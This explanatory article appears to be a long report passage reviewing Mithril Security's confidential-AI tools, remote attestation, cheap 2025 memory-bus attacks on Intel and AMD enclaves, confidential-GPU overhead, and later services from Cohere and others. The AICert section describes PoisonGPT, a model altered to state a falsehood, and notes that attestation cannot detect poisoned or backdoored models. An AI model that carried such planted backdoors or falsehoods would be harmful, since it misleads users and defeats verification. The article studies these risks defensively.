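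Microsoft has since published the root certificate for Azure's vTPMs, along with the intermediate certificates that connect it to each attestation key, in its *Trusted launch FAQs*. The root certificate dates from June 2023, though customers may not have been able to use it until later. In *Choosing your GPU stack to deploy Confidential AI*, Millet explained that Mithril chose Azure for version 2 because Microsoft was willing to provide such a certificate, while some other cloud providers would give the key only to the virtual machine's owner. The version 2 README describes a client that checks whether quotes come from genuine vTPMs. Mithril therefore seems to have closed the endorsement gap in version 2, though its TPM guide still includes the old warning.

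The other gaps appear to remain. The README labels version 2 a prototype, and Mithril Security's *Quick Tour* still warns that this version lacks the full security features and that users should not test it with confidential information. Quarkslab's audit covered BlindAI, and Mithril doesn't seem to have published an audit of either version of BlindLlama. The last recorded change to version 2's code was in March 2025, after H Company bought Mithril.

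### BlindChat in the browser and on a server

Mithril built BlindChat for people who wanted a private chatbot without writing any code. The first release, later renamed BlindChat Local, sent no prompts to a server, so users did not have to trust one. Mithril Security's *Introducing BlindChat, an open-source and privacy-by-design Conversational AI fully in-browser* (2023) describes how the team adapted Hugging Face's Chat-UI, an open-source chat interface that normally needs a server. They used transformers.js, a library for running models in a web page, to run LaMini-Flan-T5-783M on the user's device. They also moved conversation storage from a server database to the browser and removed usage data collection.

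More than 1,000 people used BlindChat in its first weeks. Millet writes in *BlindChat* that about 30% of them tried it on mobile devices, most of which were not powerful enough. The hosted version, which used BlindLlama to run Llama 2 70B, launched in November 2023, according to Product Hunt.

| | BlindChat Local | Hosted BlindChat |
|---|---|---|
| Model | LaMini-Flan-T5, 783 million parameters | Llama 2, 70 billion parameters |
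| Where it runs | In the user's browser | On cloud GPUs |
| Download | About 700 MB for the model | No model download |
| Device | A reasonably powerful computer | Any device that can run the web page |
| Where prompts go | They stay on the device | To the attested virtual machine |

The hosted model had about 90 times as many parameters as the local one. Mithril Security's *Confidential AI Assistant* compared its quality to GPT-3.5's but gave no test results. Mithril rated the local version's capabilities "low" and the hosted version's "high", which is fair given their difference in size.

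Mithril also rated the privacy of both versions "high", which obscures an important difference in what users have to trust. BlindChat Local needs no attestation because the prompt never reaches a server. Users still have to trust the web page, which could in principle send their text somewhere, but they can watch its network traffic. Hosted BlindChat depended on BlindLlama's attestation and on the cloud provider. Mithril, the company being checked, also supplied the web page that carried out the checks. In summer 2024 Millet was still promising a second version with attestation that users could inspect.

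Millet nevertheless told readers they could use the hosted service for confidential company data, which conflicted with BlindLlama's documentation. BlindChat Local was safer for anyone with confidential data, if its small model was good enough for the task.

### AICert: where a model came from

BlindLlama could show that a server had loaded a particular set of weights, but not how they had been produced. Mithril Security's *Open Source Is Crucial for AI Transparency but Needs More Tooling* describes how the company had demonstrated this danger with PoisonGPT, a copy of the open model GPT-J-6B that it altered to name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. Mithril developed AICert in response, shelved it, and later resumed work on it with the Future of Life Institute.

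Publishing the training code and data does not let an outsider check a developer's account of how a model was trained. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) points out that repeating the training with the same code and data can produce different weights. AICert instead records the process as it happens. According to Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview*, the tool starts an Azure virtual machine with a known operating system, records hashes of the base model and training inputs in PCR 14, fine-tunes the model, records a hash of the new weights in PCR 8 and requests a signed quote. The quote ties the weights to the inputs, so weights that are later altered will no longer match the recorded hash.

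The client library checks the software stack automatically, but it has no expected hashes for the inputs and outputs. Users have to compare those by hand, and a hash is informative only to someone who has the data or trusts a person who has examined it.

Aguirre and Millet called AICert a proof of concept. It covered fine-tuning but not training from scratch, and no third party had audited it. It also could not detect poisoned models or data, so a developer could start from a tampered base model, or train on data that plants a backdoor, and still obtain a valid certificate. Their article also suggests that a verifier could confirm fine-tuning introduced no backdoors, but AICert cannot establish this by itself. Someone has to inspect the code and data, and may still miss a well-hidden backdoor. Mithril Security's *Welcome to AICert!* is clearer on this point, leaving that inspection to the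 AI community or the end user. It also warns against using AICert in production.

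## How to judge whether the privacy guarantee holds

Mithril Security promised that the provider of BlindAI or hosted BlindChat could not read what the user sent. Five questions help to judge any service that comes with this promise: whom the user still has to trust, what the attestation proves, whether the hardware resists attack, how much overhead the protection adds, and whether anyone still maintains the code.

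### Whom does the user still have to trust?

With BlindAI on SGX, users had to trust Intel but not Mithril or the machine's owner. BlindLlama used GPUs for speed, but users had to trust the cloud provider again. A newer design removes the need to trust the provider by pairing a confidential GPU with a CPU that encrypts a whole virtual machine, using AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX.

| Must the user trust... | SGX enclave (BlindAI) | Attested virtual machine with a vTPM (BlindLlama) | Confidential GPU with a protected CPU |
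|---|---|---|---|
| the AI provider? | No, if someone has checked the code | No, if someone has checked the code | No, if someone has checked the code |
| the cloud provider? | No, apart from physical attacks | Yes | Not in principle, but often in practice |
| the chipmaker? | Intel | Makers of the ordinary CPU and GPU | Nvidia, plus AMD or Intel |

Mithril Security conceded that BlindLlama "implies some level of trust in Cloud providers". This understates the trust required, since the cloud provider can read the machine's memory. *Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs* (2023) calls reliance on a cloud provider's vTPM "at odds with confidential computing" and proposes running the vTPM inside encrypted memory instead.

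Mithril also compared BlindLlama's security to that of Azure OpenAI, where Microsoft runs the model on its own machines. A customer who trusts Microsoft could use that service instead. BlindLlama's advantage was limited to letting the customer use an open model hosted by a small start-up without also having to trust the start-up.

In 2024 Millet gave customers much the same advice. He recommended the vTPM version to customers who trusted their cloud provider and wanted to choose their GPU freely. For those who did not trust the infrastructure, he recommended Nvidia's H100 with SEV-SNP or TDX. Mithril had added SEV-SNP support to its operating system by then but had not published the code.

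Even with the newer hardware, a customer may have to trust the cloud provider, and Nvidia's part is hard to check. Millet warned that most clouds offered only some of the CPU's attestation features, so a customer might have to use the provider's own attestation procedure. Hazy Research designed its private chat demonstration to exclude the cloud provider, but the machines ran closed-source Azure code, so the researchers acknowledged that the demo required trust in Azure. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of Nvidia's confidential GPUs, describes the system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect.

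### What does the attestation prove?

Attestation identifies the code a machine has loaded but does not show that the code is safe, so someone independent still has to read the source code. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, explains why the build needs checking too.

Whoever compiles the program can add code to it, and so can an outsider who breaks into the build system. The paper describes a 2016 demonstration in which a tool for building SGX enclaves downloaded other tools over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have replaced them.

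The most convincing remedy is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the published source gets exactly the same bytes. Without one, analysts can use specialised tools to compare the compiled program with its source, or users can rely on a program that a third party has built and vetted.

BlindAI does fairly well on this check because its source code is public, its trusted program is small and its server was audited. Users could compile the server themselves, but this helped them check a server hosted by Mithril only if their build was identical to Mithril's.

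BlindLlama's privacy guarantee is harder to verify than BlindAI's, because it has no known audit and outsiders may not be able to reproduce its model files. Reviewers would also have far more code to read, since BlindLlama's measured machine held an operating system, Kubernetes and Nvidia's model server, while BlindAI put only one program in the enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that treating a whole virtual machine as the protected area makes GPUs easier to include but gives attackers more to attack.

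### Does the hardware hold?

BlindAI's threat model excluded attackers with physical access to the machine. That exclusion was easier to defend in 2023, when the best-known estimate of the cost of equipment for spying on a server's memory traffic was about $170,000. In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that cost far less, each using a small device placed between the processor and its memory.

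Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built Battering RAM. A team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap (SecurityWeek, *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*), then extended it to newer chips in *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026).

| Attack | Equipment cost | Chips | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | Third-generation Intel Xeon with SGX; AMD servers with SEV-SNP | Data from protected memory |
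| WireTap | Under $1,000 | Third-generation Intel Xeon with SGX | The key that signs SGX attestations |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Fifth-generation Intel Xeon with SGX and TDX; AMD Zen 5 with SEV-SNP | Intel's Provisioning Certification Key (PCK); signing keys from a program in a protected AMD machine |

Intel states in *TEE.fail* (2025), its response to the research, that the newest attack also applies to fourth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors. Huynh timed BlindAI on a third-generation Xeon in 2022.

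All three attacks work because these processors always encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way, so an observer can recognise repeated values without the encryption key. Intel's earlier SGX chips for personal computers did not have this weakness. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel gave up that protection in the server version so that the chips could encrypt up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes.

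Stolen keys are more damaging than stolen data because they let an attacker forge attestations. A BlindAI client trusts a quote because its signatures lead through the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK) to Intel. Chuang and colleagues extracted a PCK from a machine that Intel's checks rated fully up to date, then used it to sign reports for software running outside any enclave. They also presented an Nvidia GPU's attestation from another computer as their own. A user could therefore see valid attestations for both the CPU and the GPU when neither was protecting the data.

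An AI provider that rents machines from Microsoft cannot easily attach a device to one of them, but it can cheat by buying its own server and extracting the key from that. BlindAI's checks, as Mithril documented them, confirm that a quote comes from a genuine Intel processor, but not where that processor is. TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system, according to Schneier on Security, but the machine's owner has that control.

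BlindLlama's second version is better protected against this fraud, even though it encrypts less. Its quotes must trace back to Microsoft's certificate, so a key from a server in the AI provider's office would be useless.

Neither Intel nor AMD plans to fix the problem in current products. Intel said after TEE.fail that it still considers such physical attacks out of scope. AMD gave the same reason for planning no mitigations in its replies to Battering RAM (*SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*) and TEE.fail (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that it could not change the encryption of existing processors with an update.

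Both chipmakers had excluded these attacks in advance, so their position is consistent. But a service that advertises protection from the machine's owner promises more than the chipmakers do. KU Leuven points out that data-centre maintenance staff or a government could get the access that Battering RAM needs.

Researchers are working on ways to prove where a machine is, or at least who manages it. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) proposes that an organisation issue a certificate for the unique identifier of each of its processors. The client then checks, in about five milliseconds, that the identifier in the attestation matches one on a certificate. A key stolen from another machine fails this check because the chipmaker's certificate ties the key to that machine's identifier. Intel has a similar scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsements, for SGX and TDX.

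These schemes assume that the organisation keeps attackers away from its own machines, and Sakurai leaves its insiders out of scope. A user who relies on a cloud provider's certificate is again trusting the provider, though with less than BlindLlama required. The provider has to guard its buildings and staff, but the processor still prevents the provider's ordinary software from reading the data. That seems reasonable for most customers of a large cloud. Such a certificate would not help AIGovTool, because its enclave could be on the premises of the customer it was meant to restrain.

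Enclaves also have flaws that can be exploited without physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted a root attestation secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors. AMD treats some software flaws as its responsibility. *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*, for example, lists AMD's updates for a bug that could let an administrator compromise protected machines on some Zen 5 products.

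### What does the protection cost?

Millet said the H100's confidential mode usually reduces computing speed by less than 5%. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 range from almost no slowdown to well over 5%.

Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) found some of the larger slowdowns in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. They served two models on Google Cloud with and without protection, and reported throughput penalties of 17.7% and 21.1%. These figures are the lost throughput divided by the protected throughput. As a share of the unprotected throughput, the losses are 15.0% and 17.5%.

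Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested Nvidia's newer B200 in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in a low overhead figure, but they also published the unfavourable results.

| Source | Hardware | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | 4–8% lower throughput, with smaller losses for larger batches and inputs |
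| Hazy Research | H100 with an AMD CPU | 22% fewer queries per second for a 3-billion-parameter model, 0.3% fewer for a 32-billion-parameter one |
| Wang and colleagues | H100 with Intel TDX | 15.0% and 17.5% lower throughput; 21.8% and 27.8% longer wait for the first token |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 with Intel TDX | 1–3% lower throughput when well configured, 30–40% with standard software; 10–13% for training on eight GPUs |

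The figures differ so much because the GPU still calculates at nearly full speed in confidential mode, and most of the delay comes from communicating with the CPU, which must encrypt the data and commands it sends. Asad and Grunseid measured 15.7 microseconds per command with protection and 3.45 without. In a test program that sent about 181 commands for each step of text generation, protection made a step take 2.41 times as long. When they bundled the commands for the GPU to run as one unit, a step took only 1.04 times as long.

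A large model gives the GPU more work per command, so the fixed delay matters less. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same pattern for Nvidia's H200, with high overhead for small inputs and batches. Wang and colleagues' results seem to contradict this, because their larger model lost more performance. But that model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, which may explain why it behaved like a small one.

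Hazy Research's attestation took two to six seconds, once per chat, so users may notice the delay at the start of a conversation more than the slower answers.

Millet's estimate is therefore fair for a large model on well-tuned software but too low in general. Even the worst of these results is far below the thousandfold slowdown that led Huynh to reject computing on encrypted data. In 2025, Pattern Labs and Anthropic still considered homomorphic encryption too immature for this use.

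### Does anyone still maintain the code?

In April 2025, Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, listed the last change to BlindAI's repository as 19 March 2024, the month Huynh built LaVague. The last recorded change to the first BlindLlama client was on 25 July 2024, and the last to version 2 was in March 2025. In May 2025 GitHub did not label the first client as archived, so a visitor might not have realised how long it had been idle.

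Outdated code is a bigger problem here than in most software because BlindAI's threat model relied on quick updates to deal with newly found flaws. That defence ended when Mithril stopped updating the code.

Attestation does not show whether a program has a known security hole. The program's hash stays the same after the hole is discovered, so a client that expects that hash will still connect. An attacker can exploit this by putting an outdated version back into service, unless the client also rejects old versions.

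An unmaintained client can also reject a legitimate server. If Microsoft updates the firmware of its virtual machines, PCR 0 changes, and a BlindLlama client that still checks for the old value should refuse to connect. Mithril's code is still useful for study, but anyone who wanted to protect confidential data with it now would first have to update its dependencies, generate new measurements and commission a fresh review.

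### Did the approach spread?

Huynh predicted that AI services would widely adopt this kind of protection. Several companies now offer it, some much larger than Mithril. Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024, and Millet soon compared Mithril's mission to what Apple was promising. Google announced Private AI Compute in November 2025.

Cohere, a developer of language models, sells a product closer to BlindLlama's original aim. Cohere's *Security Model* describes Model Vault Encrypted, which runs the model on a confidential Nvidia GPU with a protected CPU. After checking the attestation, the customer's software encrypts each prompt with a key generated inside the protected machine. Cohere publishes the code and uses reproducible builds, so the design resolves most of the attestation questions BlindLlama left open.

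Cohere says customers don't need to trust it or the cloud provider. But it also says they have to trust some closed-source firmware and virtual devices from the hardware vendor and the cloud platform, so they still depend partly on the cloud provider. Cohere names physical attacks as a remaining risk and gives chip probing and power analysis as examples. The 2025 attacks required neither, so a customer should ask how Cohere knows where its machines are.

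Tinfoil, a company that hosts models in enclaves, discusses the limits of confidential computing openly but inconsistently in *What is Confidential Computing?*. It calls the attestation report "unforgeable", then acknowledges further down the page that researchers have forged attestations for Intel TDX. It also says such attacks take significant resources, which is hard to reconcile with equipment costing less than $1,000.

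Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes work with Tinfoil on protecting a model's weights as well as the user's prompts. The model's owner releases the decryption key only after verifying the enclave, much as the custodian did in AIGovTool. Red Hat presented this as exploratory and did not promise a product. It also mentioned that Microsoft already offered confidential inference on Azure.

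Huynh was right that larger companies would adopt the approach, but the existence of these services does not show how many people use them or that Mithril influenced them. The arrival of confidential GPUs, which Mithril could not get in 2023, is a simpler explanation for the timing of services such as Cohere's.

Anthropic's paper with Pattern Labs sets out design principles rather than describing a service, and it covers theft of the model as much as the risk that providers might read prompts. For models whose theft would be most dangerous, it cites a recommendation from the research organisation RAND that the enclave protect the weights against physical attacks. Intel and AMD exclude the 2025 attacks from what their server enclaves are meant to withstand.
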